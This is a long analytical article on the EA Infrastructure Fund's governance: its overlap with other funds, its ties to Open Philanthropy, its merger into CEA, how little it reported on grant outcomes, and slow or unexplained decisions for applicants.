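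A member of the team called the example unrealistic and said they would probably split the money and look for other funders to complete both grants. They also leaned towards using their own judgment to spend donations, since many donors wanted to defer to experts. Another donor objected that overlapping funds work like a tax on people who want to support meta work but not longtermism. Max Daniel replied that people buy newspapers with overlapping coverage all the time, and that many projects don't fit neatly into one fund.

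Daniel was right that EA Funds couldn't draw perfect boundaries, but donors to this fund had to wait for a payout report to see how it had used their money, while a newspaper's donors can see its coverage the next morning. The managers needed to be clearer in advance about what they would fund, and Michelle Hutchinson accepted this.

The fund's managers gave a fuller answer in December 2023 with their plan to focus on "principles-first" effective altruism rather than any single cause. The plan was more useful to worried donors than the promise to hire different people, because it narrowed what the fund would support, whoever ran it. It was not a strict rule, and some of the fund's money in 2024 still went to community building around particular causes.

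### Separating from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the Infrastructure Fund had made the scope problem worse. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, a copy of the grant entry, records $7,783,000 over two years for the Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund to regrant. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under growing the community that works to improve the long-run future, so a fund meant to serve every cause was drawing on a longtermist budget.

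In 2023 EA Funds described how closely it had become linked with Open Philanthropy. Daniel, the Infrastructure Fund's chair, had taken a job at Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Asya Bergal, the chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, worked there too. Claire Zabel supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British arm. As a board member, she met regularly with the head of EA Funds and advised on everything from daily problems to strategy.

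There is no evidence that Zabel told the managers what to fund. Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its grants, and EA Funds said that Open Philanthropy could see little of the platform's work beyond what individual employees saw. Its influence seems to have come mostly from the managers' deference. The head of EA Funds recalled several conversations with managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than even its own grantmaker thought necessary. This is a problem for donors who want a second opinion, because they don't get one if the fund tries to guess Open Philanthropy's view.

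EA Funds and Open Philanthropy agreed that Daniel and Bergal would step down as chairs, and that the head of EA Funds would meet a different board member. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let Open Philanthropy staff chair its funds again, but did not firmly commit to this. Both organisations hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with it.

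To soften the change, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Zabel wrote that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy. The offer therefore excluded donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, since they could have become the next dominant funder.

The Infrastructure Fund expected about $67,000 a month in donations and another $134,000 from Open Philanthropy's match, for a total of about $200,000. EA Funds thought the fund could find $800,000 of good projects a month. To fund them all, donors would have had to give four times the expected amount, or $1.6 million over the six months. Open Philanthropy would then have added $3.2 million, just under the match's limit. At the expected rate, donors would claim only about $800,000 of the match.

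EA Funds does not appear to have published how much they claimed. Other donors do not seem to have replaced Open Philanthropy's money, since the fund made $1.4 million of grants in 2024. That is about $117,000 a month, less than even the pessimistic forecast. The narrower remit may explain part of the drop, but the fund still seems to have lost much of its budget by becoming independent.

EA Funds was also not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which continued to pay for its staff. After a round of support in November 2022, Open Philanthropy made two more grants for operating costs, totalling $602,000. Paying salaries gives a funder less direct influence over grants than supplying the grant money, but Open Philanthropy could still put the platform in serious trouble by withdrawing its support.

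### Back inside CEA

Effective Ventures eventually started to break up, as Ludwig had wanted. But EA Funds, which runs the Infrastructure Fund, merged with CEA instead of becoming independent, so the fund is now part of an organisation it used to support.

In the merger announcement, Caleb and colleagues conceded that projects that "compete" with CEA might find it harder to get money, which was in tension with CEA's goal of diversifying the movement's funding. They also admitted that grantmakers inside CEA might favour its interests in ways they could not fully correct. They judged that a more stable organisation was worth the risk, and said they would welcome other funders.

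The promise not to pay CEA's running costs addresses the original complaint about grants to CEA. It doesn't protect a new conference organiser or online forum that might draw people away from CEA's own conferences or forum. Such a project could be denied a grant even if no manager had a personal conflict to declare, and CEA reviews every recommendation before paying.

Few people objected at the time. One commenter thanked the organisers, and another liked that they included a section on tradeoffs. Karolina Sarek, who chaired the Animal Welfare Fund, welcomed the extra help with fundraising and said her team would keep making its own recommendations. The Infrastructure Fund's managers have more reason to worry than her team does, because their fund works in the same field as CEA.

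The fund's new Head will also run Community Building Grants, so a local group that the Head turns down for one source of money may have to ask the same person for the other. When EA Funds advertised the post in 2026, Loic Watine argued that having the fund and CEA's own programmes in one organisation would give a more coherent view of what the movement needs. He also said that the fund is valuable partly because it can support work CEA would not prioritise. Supporting such work will sometimes require the Head to fund a rival of CEA, their own employer.

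## What donors learn about results and applicants about rejections

Fund managers can make bad grants even when they have no conflicts of interest, and donors to the fund have had few ways to find out. In September 2022 an anonymous community member published a long review of CEA's community-building work, with a section on EA Funds. According to the review, donors had given roughly $50 million to the platform's four funds since 2017. The funds had made hundreds of grants with this money, but EA Funds had never published a post-grant assessment of whether a grant achieved its purpose.

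The reviewer openly set out to find problems. But staff from CEA and EA Funds had read drafts, and CEA's head did not dispute the facts when he replied.

The complaints about assessments and data both applied to all four funds. EA Funds published each round of each fund as a separate document, so anyone analysing the grants had to copy them into a spreadsheet by hand. One chart on its website was plainly out of date, showing that several funds had paid out nothing for over a year. Fund balances also looked too high for the donations shown elsewhere on the site. EA Funds staff told the reviewer that the balances were reasonable given recent grants, but outsiders couldn't check this.

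The review gave details of the Infrastructure Fund's late reporting. In April 2022 someone asked when the next payout report would appear, and a fund representative promised it by the end of June. It came out in mid-July and covered grants from September to December 2021, so donors waited between six and ten months to read about them. The Long-Term Future Fund missed its own deadline by about three months. CEA's list of mistakes had described the irregular updates of 2018 as a problem solved in 2019, but the reviewer, who gave to EA Funds, had received only sporadic emails.

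CEA's head answered that the problems with EA Funds had been fixed around the time CEA gave up control of the platform and had returned afterwards, so CEA left the later problems off its list. This is a fair answer about late reports, since the managers did publish detailed reports for a while. It doesn't explain the missing assessments, because CEA hadn't published any while it ran the platform either.

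CEA was also reluctant to publish assessments of its own grants. It had reviewed some of the grants from its EA Grants programme, and in 2019 a staff member promised a write-up, but CEA published only a short summary describing a mixed record. In 2022 CEA's head declined to publish more, saying that the programme had been too badly run for others to learn much from it and that staff time was valuable. But others could probably learn from what went wrong, especially people running similar programmes.

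### Why the managers measured so little

When the managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund took public questions in June 2021, after their first grant round, someone asked whether they made forecasts about their grants or wrote down in advance what signs of success they hoped to see. Buck Shlegeris said he planned to check in with grantees, mostly to get better at grantmaking and to decide whether to renew their funding. But he normally made no specific forecasts, because turning a hope into something measurable was "hard and scary", and he felt vaguely guilty about this. He expected finding a reasonable measure to take more effort than thinking about whether the grant was good, and he preferred to recognise success when he saw it.

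Max Daniel had a number or a rough distribution of outcomes in mind for fewer than one grant in ten. He remembered doing only one rough cost-effectiveness calculation in the round, for a children's book, to check that the idea wasn't hopeless.

Judging the fund by its results is hard partly because a few grants probably do most of the good. Shlegeris expected more than half of his impact to come from the best quarter of his grants. When Daniel was asked about harm, his first reaction was that close to half of grantees might turn out to have a negative total effect, if an all-knowing observer could add up every consequence. He included effects that were only slightly negative, and thought the gains from the good grants would be much larger. He also thought that far fewer grantees would look harmful by any standard people could apply within 20 years. If he is right, donors would learn fairly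 little about the fund's overall value from a list of which projects met their goals.

Results may also take years to appear. A student who joins a university group this year may take a useful job five years from now, and nobody knows what the student would have done without the group. In 2022, CEA's head said that CEA's own work with groups had no clean outcome measures like those in malaria research. He preferred interviews, case studies and quick feedback to experiments.

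A commenter quoted in the review suggested something more modest than a randomised trial, such as comparing groups' results in the years before and after they get a paid organiser. That would be worth doing, but the fund is too small to do it well alone, having made 40 grants in 2024 across seven kinds of work. It would do better to pool its data with CEA's Community Building Grants, which pay for organisers at more groups. This should be easier once one person runs both.

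The fund could also do much simpler checks. It could report whether the Czech association gave away its books, and how many of the recipients later came to an event. It could say whether Effective Altruism Australia's new chief executive raised more than the $93,000 the fund put towards the salary. These facts wouldn't prove that the grants did good, but they would reveal clear failures. Managers could collect them in the check-ins they already planned.

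The managers were also reluctant to publish what they knew. Michelle Hutchinson found it hard to write a full and balanced account of a grant without publicly criticising the grantee. Shlegeris said more detail would force him to explain how promising he found one person compared with another, and that phrasing this inoffensively took time and wasn't much fun. Jonas Vollmer thought few people read the detailed reports, so he wanted to produce them only every year or two, especially when new managers joined, and spend the time saved on finding projects. Daniel agreed, though he had written some of the longest reports and found they helped him think.

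These are decent reasons to write less about why a grant looked good in advance, but weaker reasons never to report its results. Managers could protect grantees by publishing only overall figures, such as the share of projects that finished, changed course or failed.

### What has appeared since

Donors can now find individual grants more easily. EA Funds lists them on its website, where Besceli sends readers for details, and outsiders have begun to use the data. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* shares its code and concludes, among other things, that EA Funds could make its statistics page clearer. Besceli also broke down the 2024 grants by type of project, which is the kind of description the 2022 reviewer had asked for.

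Payout reports have continued, but irregularly. EA Funds published one on the fund's March 2024 recommendations. In November 2025 Besceli promised a general update and another payout report within weeks, then changed this to months because weeks seemed too optimistic. The Animal Welfare Fund has reported much more quickly. According to EA Funds, that fund published its report on April to June 2025 on 21 July and its report on the second half of the year on 21 January 2026, each about three weeks after the period ended.

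The Infrastructure Fund still doesn't appear to have published a systematic assessment of its past grants. When Caleb and colleagues announced the merger in 2025, they said they were excited to explore several ideas, including saying more about grantees' impact, but warned that some of them might not happen.

### Applicants left waiting

The best-documented complaint from an applicant concerns this fund. A psychotherapist who worked with members of the movement applied in October 2023 for money to treat people who couldn't afford therapy. He needed an answer by 24 November, and an automatic reply told him to expect one by then, but none came. In late January, after the fund had missed two more dates, the manager handling the application wrote that the fund was interested in making a grant on slightly different terms, subject to legal review. The psychotherapist took this as a yes and stopped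 accepting new clients.

In late February the psychotherapist learned that the lawyers might still block the grant. The manager promised an update within two weeks and missed that deadline too. By 8 March, 140 days after applying, the psychotherapist had sent 35 emails to three managers and decided to publish his story.

Some readers thought the applicant had relied too much on the fund's expression of interest. One philosopher, who had recently had a good experience with the fund, compared it to quitting a job because another university seems keen to hire you. Another reader pointed out that a therapist can't ethically drop patients when a grant arrives, so the applicant had to stop taking new ones early or delay the project. The same reader thought the applicant had made mistakes, but that a manager who keeps missing promised dates should start promising later ones. That seems right, since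 the missed dates caused most of the harm. The exact wording of the emails is still unknown because the manager asked the applicant not to post them at that point.

Others replied with similar stories. One had applied to the Infrastructure Fund in spring 2023 and described a very slow process and poor communication. Another had waited four months, but for the Long-Term Future Fund. A third won a grant after long delays and attributed the delays to overworked staff in a difficult legal situation.

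The head of EA Funds responded with figures for all the funds together. People who had applied in the previous 90 days had waited 25 days on average, with a median of 20. One applicant objected that counting only recent applications leaves out the longest waits. The psychotherapist, for example, had applied too early to be counted. The applicant asked for percentiles based on older applications, and the head of EA Funds thought this reasonable. He also reported an average satisfaction score of 4.67 out of 5 from a feedback form, but didn't know what share of applicants had filled it in.

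The only figure for the Infrastructure Fund alone is a guess that one of its managers made, without looking it up, in *Update EAIF is now more funding constrained*, a discussion from May 2025. The manager put the median wait at around four weeks and said that some applications took much longer. If so, more than half of applicants waited longer than the 21 days in which EA Funds said it "usually" made grants. *Evaluation Process Update*, a copy of the EA Funds website from August 2025, still included the 21-day figure, below a notice that many applicants should expect extra delays.

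### Rejection without reasons

The clearest acceptance figure is still from 2021, when the managers funded 25 of 79 applications. The fund therefore rejects most applicants, often without explanation. In 2022, the founder of EA Romania went to the fund's office hours at a London conference to ask for more detail about an application, and met many people with the same complaint. The answers were polite but not very helpful.

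Another applicant did get a call with a fund manager. According to this account, the manager raised concerns that the application had already addressed and in the end could not defend the rejection. The applicant had wanted "either feedback or funding" and received neither. The account is weak evidence about the fund today because it is anonymous and was published years after the call. Its author also warned that the managers had probably changed and that some details might be wrong.

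In *Hamp's Shortform*, Hamp, who had spent almost a year building a community as a volunteer, found being rejected for funding "extremely demotivating". It is not clear which fund this was, but one commenter assumed it was the Infrastructure Fund and complained that its web page gave applicants no real idea of why it might turn them down.

In 2021 the managers offered feedback if they had something particularly useful to say or if an application had scored unusually well in their internal vote. An EA Funds grantmaker later argued that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time, especially for rejected applicants, though he thought this was less true of meta work than of longtermist work. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, by a guest manager of the Infrastructure Fund, advises applicants to treat a rejection without feedback as a signal to rethink, ask someone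 less busy for advice and apply again.

A rejection is hard to interpret because managers turn down projects when the idea is weak, when it doesn't suit the applicant, or when they fear it would do harm. Someone with a good idea and the wrong skills should find a partner, while someone with a harmful idea should drop it. A one-line reason would often be enough to tell applicants why they were rejected, though managers would understandably hesitate to write "we don't think you are the right person".

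Applicants also have few other funders to approach. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), a research group that also advises donors, estimated that Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and one other funder supplied 82% of meta funding between 2021 and 2023.

### The 2025 pause

The merger with CEA caused another delay. Effective Ventures and CEA stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025, and anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least August for money.

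Applicants had trouble working out which parts of the grant process had stopped. The merger announcement said that managers would keep evaluating applications, but a later notice said they probably wouldn't get through all of them by 1 June. One person asked whether the Infrastructure Fund could answer by mid-August. EA Funds replied that evaluation would continue and only due diligence and payments would stop, but it couldn't say how likely it was to answer by then.

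Local groups were worse off because CEA also paused its own payments to them during the same two months. In its notice, which also covered EA Funds, CEA said that Effective Ventures needed time to wind up its grantmaking systems and that CEA needed time to test the new ones. CEA mentioned the Infrastructure Fund as an occasional alternative for groups, but any that applied after 9 May would also have to wait until August for money.

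The effects continued into August, when the Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were giving priority to American nonprofits and registered British charities, so individuals and informal groups waited even longer. The Animal Welfare Fund had no such restriction.

### Is staff time the explanation?

CEARCH's April 2024 report on meta funding, which the leaders of a rival funder had commissioned, found wide agreement that the leadership of EA Funds had not performed too well and that the Infrastructure Fund was not running smoothly. CEARCH blamed this partly on a lack of capacity. It doubted that the fund could fully support the movement's meta work, but thought some improvements would be fairly straightforward, such as hiring people to process grants.

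An EA Funds employee replied that the parts about EA Funds were mostly wrong or misleading. Many of the views CEARCH attributed to the leadership came from notes on one informal call, and CEARCH hadn't shared a draft. He said other funders were as slow or slower, and that hiring was difficult because bad grant decisions are costly and other grantmakers in the movement had struggled to recruit. He conceded that evaluation was slower than EA Funds wanted, that the Infrastructure Fund had at times been understaffed, and that EA Funds could do significantly more on hiring. He also called the complaint about missing success metrics reasonable.

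CEARCH stood by its notes and said it was judging EA Funds by the timetable EA Funds had published. That is the better standard for applicants, who plan around the dates they are given. The employee looks right about hiring so far, given how long the search for a Head of the fund has lasted. Nobody outside the call can settle what the leadership said. CEARCH had also warned, when discussing a different finding, that people who had failed to get funding might be more eager to answer its survey. The same bias could have made the fund look worse.

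Both sides agreed that the fund was short of staff, which probably explains much of the lateness. The shortage explains less of why the fund told donors and applicants so little. In 2021 the managers chose to write fewer reports and set no measures of success, partly because they found the work awkward or unrewarding. Some fixes would also take very little time. One commenter on the psychotherapist's post suggested quoting longer waits, publishing percentiles for waiting times and warning applicants early when a decision looked likely to be late.

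In April 2026 EA Funds admitted that some applicants had waited too long and that it had communicated too little. Loic Watine's plan for full-time leadership should help with both, and the Animal Welfare Fund's prompt reports are a good sign. But the new Head will have many other duties, and the plan includes no commitment to assess past grants or explain rejections. Whether either happens will depend largely on what the Head thinks donors and applicants are owed.
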